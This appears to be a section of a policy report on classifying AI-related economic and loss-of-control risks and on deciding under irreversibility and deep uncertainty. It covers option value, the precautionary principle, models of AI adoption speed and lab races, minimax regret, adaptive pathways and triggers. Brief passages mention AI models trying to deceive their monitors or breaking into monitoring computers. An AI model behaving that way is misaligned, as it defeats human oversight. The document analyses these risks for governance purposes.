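John Maynard Keynes would have called some decline in work a success. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he expected that within a hundred years people might need to work only 15 hours a week. Disagreement over whether less work is harmful matters a great deal when judging a permanent decline, but it hardly affects how to judge displacement or a jobs slump, because most people who lose a job against their will are plainly worse off.

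How much unemployment AI causes depends heavily on how a society shares out the remaining work. If paid hours fall by 20%, everyone could move from a five-day to a four-day week, or one worker in five could lose their job while the rest work the same hours as before.

Cheap machine labour might produce enough for a government to replace every lost wage, if voters and politicians agreed to it. Optimists and pessimists about a world with little paid work often disagree more about whether people would receive that money than about the value of work.

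Some people would object to mass unemployment even if everyone had enough money. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but AI is better than they are at everything that used to give their lives meaning. People might find new purposes or reserve some activities for themselves, but Grey and Segerie question whether artificially preserved meaning would satisfy anyone. Others fear that people whose work nobody needs would lose political influence, as in gradual disempowerment. In the IRGC's terms, the risk is ambiguous as well as uncertain, because better wage data would not settle whether a financially comfortable life without a job is a good one.

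### A class for each claim

No published work appears to sort these claims into Klinke and Renn's classes, so the table gives this report's own assignments.

| Claim | Probability | Damage | Reversibility | Delay | Class | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | High; has probably begun | Severe for some people, limited for the economy | Money can replace lost pay, but not lost years of a career | Months to years | None; close to the normal area | Medusa |
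| Jobs slump | Unknown | High, but comparable to past recessions | Mostly reversible for the economy, less so for individuals | Years | Cyclops | Cassandra |
| Permanent decline | Unknown and disputed | From a benefit to a disaster | Perhaps irreversible at an acceptable cost | Probably decades, possibly less | Pythia | Pandora |

Job displacement falls outside the six classes for much the same reason as road accidents. Each loss is limited and the total is fairly predictable, so a government can weigh the costs against the benefits and compensate the people affected. Klinke and Renn use the Medusa class for risks that alarm the public but that experts consider small. It would fit if public alarm were the main problem, but the label would be unfair to people whose earnings never recover.

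A temporary slump in jobs belongs in the Cyclops class because past recessions give a fair idea of the damage, but nobody can say how likely AI is to cause one. For a permanent decline, the damage is unclear too, which suggests Pythia. Pandora is the nearest alternative because the change would be widespread and lasting. But Pandora risks must also be almost impossible to compensate for, and AI might produce enough wealth to replace the lost wages. This is the main difference from a gradual surrender of control to AI, which no payment could make up for.

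Neither of the larger claims belongs in the Cassandra class for now. The harm could come late, as it does with Cassandra risks, but the class also requires a well-established probability, and here experts disagree. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Anyone who chose Cassandra now would be assuming that the people giving the warning are right. Planners can still add the measures for Cassandra risks, as they can for a gradual surrender of control.

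### Evidence that would change the class

As more firms call their staff back to the office, it should get easier to tell whether remote work or AI caused the fall in junior hiring. If those firms hire juniors again while using more AI, remote work was probably the main cause. That would also suggest the fall can be reversed, because employers could redesign hybrid work around training, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* argues. If junior hiring stays low in the offices that use AI most, the case that AI is displacing junior workers becomes much stronger.

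A jobs slump would move from Cyclops towards Cassandra if the losses spread from young workers to experienced ones, if layoffs rose while hiring fell, and if total employment shrank while the economy kept growing. The last sign matters most because output and employment fall together in an ordinary recession. If firms used AI heavily for several years and total employment did not fall, the probability of a slump would look low, and Damocles would be the better class.

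The most useful evidence about a permanent decline would be whether people or AI do new kinds of work. People have stayed employed through earlier waves of automation partly because they got much of the new work that technology created. If AI began to take over new kinds of work almost as soon as they appeared, and real wages fell across most occupations even in years of strong growth, a permanent decline would become more probable and the risk would move towards Cassandra. Evidence that governments could not tax the gains from AI, for example because its owners could easily move them abroad, would make compensation less likely and point to Pandora instead.

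## How should decisions change when harm cannot be undone?

Evidence on whether AI will permanently reduce paid work may take decades to arrive, and by then the harm may be impossible to undo. But a government that acts at once may pay for protection against a danger that never appears. Economists compare these two mistakes by putting a value on the freedom to decide later.

### The value of keeping a choice open

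*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness while people are still learning what it is worth. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who ignores the chance to learn will undervalue preservation. The economist Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" the same year.

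Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, it arises when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a new technology will yield either +10 or −8 units in each of two periods. The two outcomes are equally likely, and everyone learns which one holds after the first period. The expected yield is 1 unit per period. The table compares four choices, without discounting.

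| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the news is good | 0 | ½ × 10 = 5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw if the news is bad | 1 | ½ × 10 = 5 | 6 |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for quasi-option value. In simplified notation, it is

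E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ is the second-period benefit without the technology, B₁ is the benefit with it, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. The left-hand term is what planners can expect if they hear the news before choosing. They get 10 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, an average of 5. The right-hand term is what they can expect if they have to choose on averages alone, which is 1. The quasi-option value is therefore 4. It can never be negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

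Waiting is 3 units better than deploying (5 instead of 2). This is less than the quasi-option value of 4 because a planner who waits gives up the expected gain of 1 in the first period. Fisher considered quasi-option value equivalent to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates them. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already waited. Someone still deciding whether to wait needs the Dixit–Pindyck value, which measures the net gain from waiting and is 3 in this example.

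If people can withdraw the technology, deploying now is worth 6 and is better than waiting, because they collect the first-period gain and still avoid the second-period loss. The decision therefore depends on how likely withdrawal is to work. With a 10% chance of failure, deploying now is worth 5.6, and with a 50% chance it is worth 4. The two choices are equal at 25%. Above that, waiting is better, even if the planner isn't certain that deployment is irreversible.

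### When waiting is a mistake

If nobody learns anything while waiting, waiting is worth only 1 unit and deploying at once is worth 2, so deploying is better even though it is irreversible. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of learning the truth adds 0.4 units to the value of waiting, so waiting becomes better once that chance exceeds 25%. A pause in AI development would therefore need a research programme, or some other reason to expect an answer before the pause ended.

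Delay can also cause permanent losses. Suppose the technology could stop a disease from spreading, but starting late would reduce its benefit in the good case from 10 units to 3. Waiting would then be worth 1.5 units, less than the 2 units from deploying now. Deaths during the delay would be as irreversible as any damage the technology might do.

A rival may also deploy the technology whatever the planner does. Suppose two suppliers would share the benefits, getting 5 units each per period, but a harmful technology would do 8 units of damage to everyone per period even if only the rival released it. Deploying now is then worth −3 and waiting is worth −5.5, because the planner suffers the damage either way and waiting loses a period of possible benefits. If both sides agreed to wait for the news, each could expect +2.5. Deploying alongside the rival is no longer better than waiting if a second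 release would add more than 2.5 units of damage per period.

### Protective measures can be irreversible too

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out that firms usually cannot recover the money they invest but can often postpone the investment until they know more about prices and costs. The same reasoning applies to a government considering an expensive safety measure, because it cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to delay protection as well as to hurry it.

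Suppose a safety system costs 4 units, which cannot be recovered, and there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. The government will know in a year, and the system will be worth buying then if the danger is real. Waiting reduces average spending from 4 units to 2, but adds half of any permanent damage that a real danger would do during the year. If that damage is 2 units, the expected loss from waiting is 3 and waiting is better, but if the damage is 10 units, the expected loss is 7 and the government should buy the system now.

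More generally, immediate protection is better on average when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, D is the permanent damage during the delay and C is the unrecoverable cost of protection. The left side is the average damage from acting too late, and the right side is the average waste from acting unnecessarily. At a probability of 1%, the damage would have to exceed 396 units to justify an unrecoverable cost of 4. A permanent loss of control might easily exceed that threshold, but only if it could happen during the delay.

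This comparison also shows why it helps to choose reversible measures. If the government could recover 3 of the 4 units after a false alarm, buying the system now would cost 2.5 units on average. That is less than the 3 units it would cost to wait, even with only 2 units of damage at stake. In a 1996 model of greenhouse gas control, the economist Charles Kolstad weighed learning more against acting before the damage was irreversible. His results suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could leave more flexibility. For AI, a duty to report accidents is fairly easy to repeal, while a long ban might drive researchers abroad for good.

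Which irreversibility matters more depends on the size of the damage, the cost of protection and the speed of learning, so theory alone cannot settle the question. The basic result about preserving land also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

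### How strong should precaution be?

The version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration is fairly weak because it applies only to cost-effective measures. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects, but may let others die of the disease it treats. Since both choices could do serious harm, a rule against taking such risks cannot help the regulator choose. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice one of the risks and overlook the other.

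*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed narrower principles. Where harm might be irreversible, regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open. This turns Arrow and Fisher's idea into a rule for governments. In the technology example, regulators should pay up to 3 units for the chance to wait. Where harm might be catastrophic, they should take the worst outcomes seriously even if these are unlikely, while considering what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

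These principles avoid Sunstein's objection because they let a regulator compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting. They also require more judgement, because every death and every wasted hour is strictly irreversible, and someone has to decide which losses are large enough to justify extra precaution.

### Repeated small chances of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong version of the precautionary principle but restrict it to "ruin", meaning total and unrecoverable loss that spreads through a whole system. Human extinction is their clearest example. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local, recoverable harm, but if an activity might cause ruin, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it will not.

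Their main argument concerns repetition. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin and people take it n times, the chance of at least one ruin is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 1% after 100 attempts, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing, so earlier winnings are no protection. Taleb and colleagues add that a long run without disaster proves little, because conclusive evidence arrives only with the ruin itself.

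They also argue that harm lasting forever is an infinite loss. Any probability of it above zero therefore gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

The repetition argument is sound if the probability stays the same and each attempt is independent. But people may learn to make an activity safer. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance never exceeds 2%. For AI, the argument is strongest if each new generation of models is at least as dangerous as the last, and weaker if safety research improves faster than the danger grows.

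The infinity argument has a more serious problem when every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose developing AI might cause extinction, but abandoning it might leave people unable to stop an engineered pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot distinguish a 10% chance of extinction from a 0.001% chance. Anyone choosing between them would still have to compare the probabilities. Taleb and colleagues treat some natural risks as having practically no chance of causing ruin, because life on Earth has survived for billions of years. That reasoning doesn't cover recent human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons, which remain whether or not anyone develops AI.

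Taleb and colleagues respond to the charge of overreach by arguing that their principle covers few cases. They exclude nuclear energy, for instance, because they consider its possible harm comparatively limited and better understood. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which scientists generally regard as no riskier to eat than other crops. Someone could accept their mathematics and still reject this conclusion, because the mathematics does not show which activities could cause ruin.

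A sudden and permanent loss of control over AI would count as ruin, and it also fits Klinke and Renn's Pandora class. The displacement of some workers plainly would not count as ruin. A permanent decline in paid work and a gradual surrender of control fall between these cases, and people disagree about how bad the final state would be. Sunstein's approach of giving something up now to keep options open suits these intermediate cases better than a ban, since their early stages are still reversible.

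### How fast should people adopt AI?

Economists have recently built these ideas into models of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster but might prove disastrous. Possible harms include disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. After a disaster, some industries could not switch back, and the damage would be larger the more capable the technology had become. Society learns about the danger simply as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

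In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. The probability that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

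In the model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do exceeds its output. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits still to come. If the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but a government would need detailed information to calculate it. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a fixed date. The economists present their analysis as a first attempt and warn that the results depend on their assumptions. For example, they assume that society is neutral about risk, and they cite work by Charles Jones in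 which the best decision about AI depends heavily on how much people dislike risk.

The assumption about how people learn of harm matters most. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that harm becomes visible only through use, and is more likely to be noticed as use widens, so a government that waits learns nothing. If people can reverse adoption, the need to learn is a reason to adopt faster. If they cannot, the need to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious, but a pessimist who would otherwise have refused the technology may find it worth trying on a limited scale.

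Gans's assumptions change the answer in the earlier example of the +10 or −8 technology. Suppose that deployment is irreversible and that the chance of detecting any harm equals the share of users who receive the technology in the first period. If no harm appears, the government deploys it fully in the second period. Releasing it to nobody in the first period is worth 1 unit, and releasing it to everyone is worth 2. The best choice is to release it to about 62% of users, which is worth about 2.6. That is still much less than the 5 units available to someone who can learn by waiting.

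How much can be learned before release depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model tries to deceive its monitors, but they show little about how a million employers will respond to it. Gans makes a similar point about schools, where a trial might show that AI makes essays harder to assess but miss the new ways of teaching that develop later. For job losses, a gradual release that governments can partly reverse therefore seems more informative than a long pause. Learning through use is much more dangerous when the risk is a permanent loss of control, because a single release could cause it.

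### Limits on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to expand a technology and can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. They find that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as information arrives. No other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests differ from society's within the model's limits.

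The firm can go more slowly than the speed limit. It will do so if it has learned something worrying that the regulator doesn't know, so society benefits from the firm's private information. Under mild assumptions, the speed limit is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the regulator must be able to enforce the limit and must start with an estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. Under deep uncertainty, experts could not agree on that estimate.

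In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could limit both the danger of an irreversible loss of control and the delay needed to reduce it. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Its main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if a lab develops AI at full speed.

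The regulator caps the danger at roughly 1% a month and allows 30 months in total, 12 more than development would take at full speed. Without better safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Researchers using all of the lab's computing power would need about 17 months to reduce the danger that much. If their work were only half as productive as assumed, they would need about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep to both the danger cap and the 30-month limit.

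Under one policy in the model, a lab does only safety research at first, then develops AI at the usual pace and puts all spare computing power into more safety work. Because computing power quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original path. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to fulfil both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Taleb and colleagues would still consider an 8% chance of permanently losing control far too high.

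The model treats the rival only as a deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three labs. Each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe. They finish in 18 months with the same assumed 75% risk, while a rule setting one pace for all three would extend development to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by only part of that amount. Gan also argues that the White House accord signed in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

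These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of competition to fit the assumed 18-month race, and no strength would fit if the risk at full speed were below about 12%. The 69-month pace is best for the labs' combined interests, which exclude the interests of customers, who would wait longer for better AI, and of people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm.

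## How should plans change when probabilities are unknown and damage comes late?

Gan's model of a cautious AI developer starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a different figure could lead to different advice. For many AI harms, especially those from the general-purpose systems that Zanotti and colleagues discuss, nobody has a reliable figure. Planners can still compare how each option would perform in several possible futures. If the damage comes late, they also have to work out when to act, because a good response can come too late to help.

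### Minimising the largest regret

Suppose a government doesn't know whether AI will progress slowly, moderately or fast. It can do nothing, restrict AI fully now, or prepare and set triggers, which are measurable conditions for taking an agreed action. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sorts possible futures in a similar way, by whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, and gives no likelihoods. The losses in the table are invented, and the figures in brackets are regrets.

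| Option | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Fast progress | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 (0) | 30 (20) | 100 (80) | 100 | 80 |
| Preparation with triggers | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 45 (25) | 45 | 25 |
| Full restriction now | 40 (40) | 30 (20) | 20 (0) | 40 | 40 |

Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option for the same future. If progress is fast, the smallest possible loss is 20, so doing nothing, which loses 100, has a regret of 80. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule in 1951. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest, which here is preparation.

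A planner who wanted only to minimise the worst loss would choose restriction. Its worst loss is 40 units, compared with 45 for preparation, but it would lose 35 more units than preparation if progress turned out to be slow. Restriction would make sense if losing 45 units meant ruin and losing 40 did not. Otherwise, preparation seems the better choice.

Rough probabilities can still help the government choose a plan. If progress can only be slow or fast, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when slow progress is more than about 92% likely, preparation when it is between about 42% and 92% likely, and restriction when it is less likely than that. Two experts who put the chance of slow progress at 50% and 90% would both choose preparation, so the government could act without settling their disagreement.

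A weakness of minimax regret is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide shutdown of AI development, with losses of 60, 50 and 0. The lowest possible loss under fast progress falls from 20 to 0, which raises preparation's largest regret to 45. Restriction's stays at 40 and the shutdown's is 60, so minimax regret now selects restriction, even though the losses from preparation and restriction have not changed. An interest group could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal to the list. Planners should check whether their choice changes when they remove options they would never adopt.

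### Robust decision making

Three possible futures are too few for a technology whose effects depend on prices, laws, rivals and many other factors. Robust decision making uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures.

The method has its roots at RAND, an American research organisation. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, considers this the wrong challenge, because a model that can't predict a war might still help a commander decide which forces to send.

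RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Decision-makers and analysts agree on the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. A computer calculates how each proposed plan would perform in a large number of plausible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for conditions that the plan's failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers compare the trade-offs, then either accept a plan or change it and go round again.

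An early application compared four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a tax combined with subsidies. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each energy source and the way news about technologies spreads. The researchers selected 1,611 futures that all reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so fitting the model to the past did little to narrow its projections. According to Lempert, the combined policy did well on both minimax regret and the range of futures in which its regret was low.

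Those two tests can give different results, and the second depends on how much regret counts as low. In the invented table, preparation keeps regret at or below 25 in all three futures, while each of the other options does so in only two. If the limit is 20 instead, every option passes in two futures, so they tie.

Counting futures can also introduce probabilities without anyone noticing. If analysts generate 900 futures with slow AI progress and 100 with fast progress, doing nothing will look good in about 90% of them, but only because the analysts chose that mix. The method is more useful for finding when a plan fails. If a minister learns that a retraining scheme fails only if job losses exceed 3% a year and tax revenue falls at the same time, the minister knows to watch those two figures.

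### Adaptive pathways in the Rhine delta

A plan can also change as the future becomes clearer. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning those changes in advance and tries it on the Dutch water system.

Planners first define success in measurable terms and compare it with what would happen under present policy. For the Rhine delta, success meant no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with a shortage no more than about once every ten years. In the scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and the Dutch population either fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million.

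Planners then list possible actions and estimate a "sell-by date" for each, which is when it would stop meeting the goals. The date depends on the scenario and only needs to be roughly right. Present policy would last about 30 years. Raising the water level by 0.1 m in the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, would be enough until 2050–2060, and raising it by 0.6 m would be enough until 2070–2090. Switching to crops that tolerate salt or drought would last beyond 2100.

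Planners then join the actions into pathways, so that a new action starts before the previous one fails. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where planners can change lines. People with different values can prefer different pathways and still agree on the first action, which in the Dutch case was to use water more efficiently.

Finally, planners decide what to do now, what to monitor, and which readings will trigger the next action. The Netherlands might need to store up to 1.5 m of extra water in the lake, but not before 2080. It could keep that option open cheaply by regulating construction near the shore, and could adapt sluices and dams when they needed maintenance anyway.

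The dates depend on how success is defined. Newer model results suggested that the first estimates matched a much stricter target, which allowed a shortage only once in 100 years. If the target allows one shortage in ten years, present policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues note that politicians sometimes keep their targets vague, so planners cannot work out when an action will fail.

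It is hard to prove that such planning works, because we can't compare the same country with and without the plan. The Dutch study was an illustration with many simplifications. There is a longer record of a plan in use on the Thames.

### London's earlier deadlines

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, protects London from high tides. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a plan for the whole estuary up to 2100. Under the plan, officials review indicators such as sea level and the condition of flood defences every five years, and they update the plan itself every ten.

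The first full update, in 2023, changed several dates. The deadline for improving defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), operators were closing the barrier more often, although the sea had not risen faster than planners had assumed. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave engineers too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for more tides.

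The other change brought forward the government's deadline for choosing a new or improved barrier for London from 2050 to 2040, though the city still needs the barrier by 2070. The Environment Agency moved the deadline to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction, not because the expected danger had changed. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for defences downstream from five years to between 10 and 15.

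Even a decision in 2040 might come too late. The Russian news item *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* (72news.ru) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed officials. If it is right, a decision in 2040 would leave 10 to 20 years for the work instead of 30.

### Lead time when capabilities grow quickly

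Lead time is the time needed to detect a problem, decide on a response and put it in place. The sea rises by millimetres a year, so an error of a few years in the lead time may be tolerable there, but the same error matters far more for AI.

The Government Office for Science cites METR figures on the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months.

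Suppose that the pace slows a little, to a doubling every four months, and that a response takes 24 months. The capability doubles six times before the response works, so it grows by a factor of

2^(24/4) = 2⁶ = 64

Task length would grow from 12 hours to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. If it doubled every eight months instead, it would grow only eightfold in the same time.

A trigger therefore has to be set well below the dangerous level. If it is set at a sixteenth of that level, four doublings remain before the danger. They take 16 months if each doubling takes four months, which is too short for the 24-month response, but 32 months if each takes eight. Planners who cannot predict the pace can shorten the response time instead. If detection takes four of the 24 months, deciding takes eight and carrying out the response takes 12, agreeing on the decision beforehand saves eight months.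 With four-month doublings, this cuts growth during the response from 64-fold to 16-fold.

This arithmetic could be wrong because the trend may speed up or slow down, and the estimate of three months rests on only two dates. It also tracks capability rather than harm. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's measure covers specific tasks at partial reliability and does not imply that models can work as independently in the real world. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. The danger might barely change for years, then jump when models gain one particular ability, such as breaking into the computers that monitor them.

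How fast a capability grows also affects how often planners should review it. A capability that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold between two five-year reviews. The trend may well break before then, but planners on a schedule suited to the Thames would find out far too late.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A short lead time is of little use if people can no longer change the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have limited the use of cars but had little idea what cars would do to cities. Fifty years later they knew, but millions of people lived in places where they needed a car.

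Collingridge, as Haasnoot and colleagues summarise him, advised making decisions that people can correct later, monitoring effects extensively and staying flexible. For example, an employer that keeps trained staff alongside an AI system pays more each year but can still withdraw the system. The extra wages buy something like the quasi-option value that Arrow and Fisher described for undeveloped wilderness.

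The dilemma describes a tendency that has exceptions. Companies had sold CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, for about 40 years before scientists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments still agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Late control is much less promising when nobody has a substitute, or when owners can use the technology to resist control.

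### How much does a distant harm count?

Discounting can make late damage look almost negligible. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, 1,000 units of damage in 100 years count as about 32 today, compared with about 370 at 1%, so the choice of rate can matter more than any estimate of the damage.

The usual justification for discounting future harm is that invested money grows. If a government invests 32 units at 3.5% a year, its successors will have almost 1,000 in a century to pay for repairs. This works only for damage that money can repair. No fund would compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI, and a catastrophe might destroy the fund as well. Economists also discount because later generations will probably be richer and so suffer less from losing a given sum, but that reason doesn't apply if the harm would make them poorer.

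In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to discount the future simply because it comes later. A smaller discount can be reasonable if there is a real chance nobody will be alive to suffer the harm, but that is a judgement about probability and planners should state it as one.

Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to give distant harms more weight, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the 1,000 units count as either 370 or 8 today, an average of about 189. A single rate of about 1.7%, well below the midpoint of 3%, would give the same result.

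Discounting can guide how much to spend on a distant harm, but not when to start responding. If damage will begin in 30 years and the response takes 25 years to put in place, the government has five years left to start, whatever discount rate it uses.

### Choosing a trigger

A good trigger comes early enough for the response to work. Officials can measure it reliably, and people who dislike the response can't easily manipulate it. Few indicators do well on all three.

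| Indicator | Early? | Measurable? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in the Thames estuary | Yes | Yes, over many years | Yes, if officials fix the period in advance |
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | Yes | Yes | No, operators decide when to close it |
| Score on a public AI test | Yes | Only until models reach the top score | No, developers can train models for the test |
| National unemployment rate | No | Yes | Mostly |

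People could use even sea-level records to argue for either acting or waiting, depending on the period they cite. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) found a rise of about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly above the plan's projection, while the average over the previous 70 years was below the projection.

The number of closures is a good trigger for maintenance, because each closure leaves less time for it, but a poor measure of sea level rise. According to the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page*, operators now also use the barrier against river floods further upstream, so it closes more often than under the original rules. An AI incident count could mislead in the same way if a new reporting law made companies disclose more incidents than before.

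Gradual changes usually make better triggers than extreme events. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a real increase may take a long time to detect. They suggest watching the area of farmland and the choice of crops, which change slowly and are easy to monitor. For jobs, the equivalent might be the share of tasks that firms hand over to AI, which could rise years before unemployment does.

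### False alarms and missed alarms

Making a trigger less sensitive reduces false alarms but means missing more real dangers. If a monthly test of AI systems gives a false alarm 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is about 70%. If officials act only after two alarms in a row, the chance that they act on false alarms falls to about 2%, provided that one month's error doesn't make another more likely, as it probably would with a badly designed test.

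Requiring a second test also makes it easier to miss a real danger and delays the response. If each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, the chance of two alarms in the first two months is only 64%. The extra month lets a capability that doubles every four months grow by 19%. That delay may be acceptable for a gradual surrender of control, but a sudden loss of control could be over before the second test.

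Planners can reduce this conflict by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm might lead to an inspection within a week, with restrictions only if the alarm is confirmed. A false alarm then wastes some inspectors' time instead of shutting down an industry. It also does less damage to trust, since people are likely to doubt the next alarm after several expensive false ones.

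Missed alarms are harder to deal with because the people responsible don't know about them at the time, as OpenAI discovered after the attack on Hugging Face. A second indicator helps only if it can detect problems that the first one misses. For example, incident reports from customers may reveal a fault that the developer's tests don't cover. Regular reviews also help because they take place even if no alarm has sounded.

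### When nobody acts on a trigger

Governments can also ignore a warning they have seen. European Union rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of national income, and a country that exceeds the limit can face penalties. In November 2003, finance ministers suspended the procedure for enforcing the limit against France and Germany, although both had exceeded it. The same trigger also failed for Greece, which had meanwhile been reporting deficits that were too low.

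The temptation to put off action is stronger when harm comes late, as with Klinke and Renn's Cassandra risks, and it grows if experts dispute the damage. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest acting at moments when public support is likely to be higher, such as during a dry year. A slow rise in AI's influence may never produce such a moment.

This can change which plan is best. In the invented table, preparation leads to a loss of 45 units if progress is fast, assuming the government acts when it reaches the trigger. Suppose the loss is 100, the same as with no action, if the government ignores the trigger. If the chance of that exceeds about 27%, preparation's largest regret, calculated from its average loss, is higher than restriction's 40. A government that does not trust its successors to respond may therefore have reason to restrict AI more tightly now.

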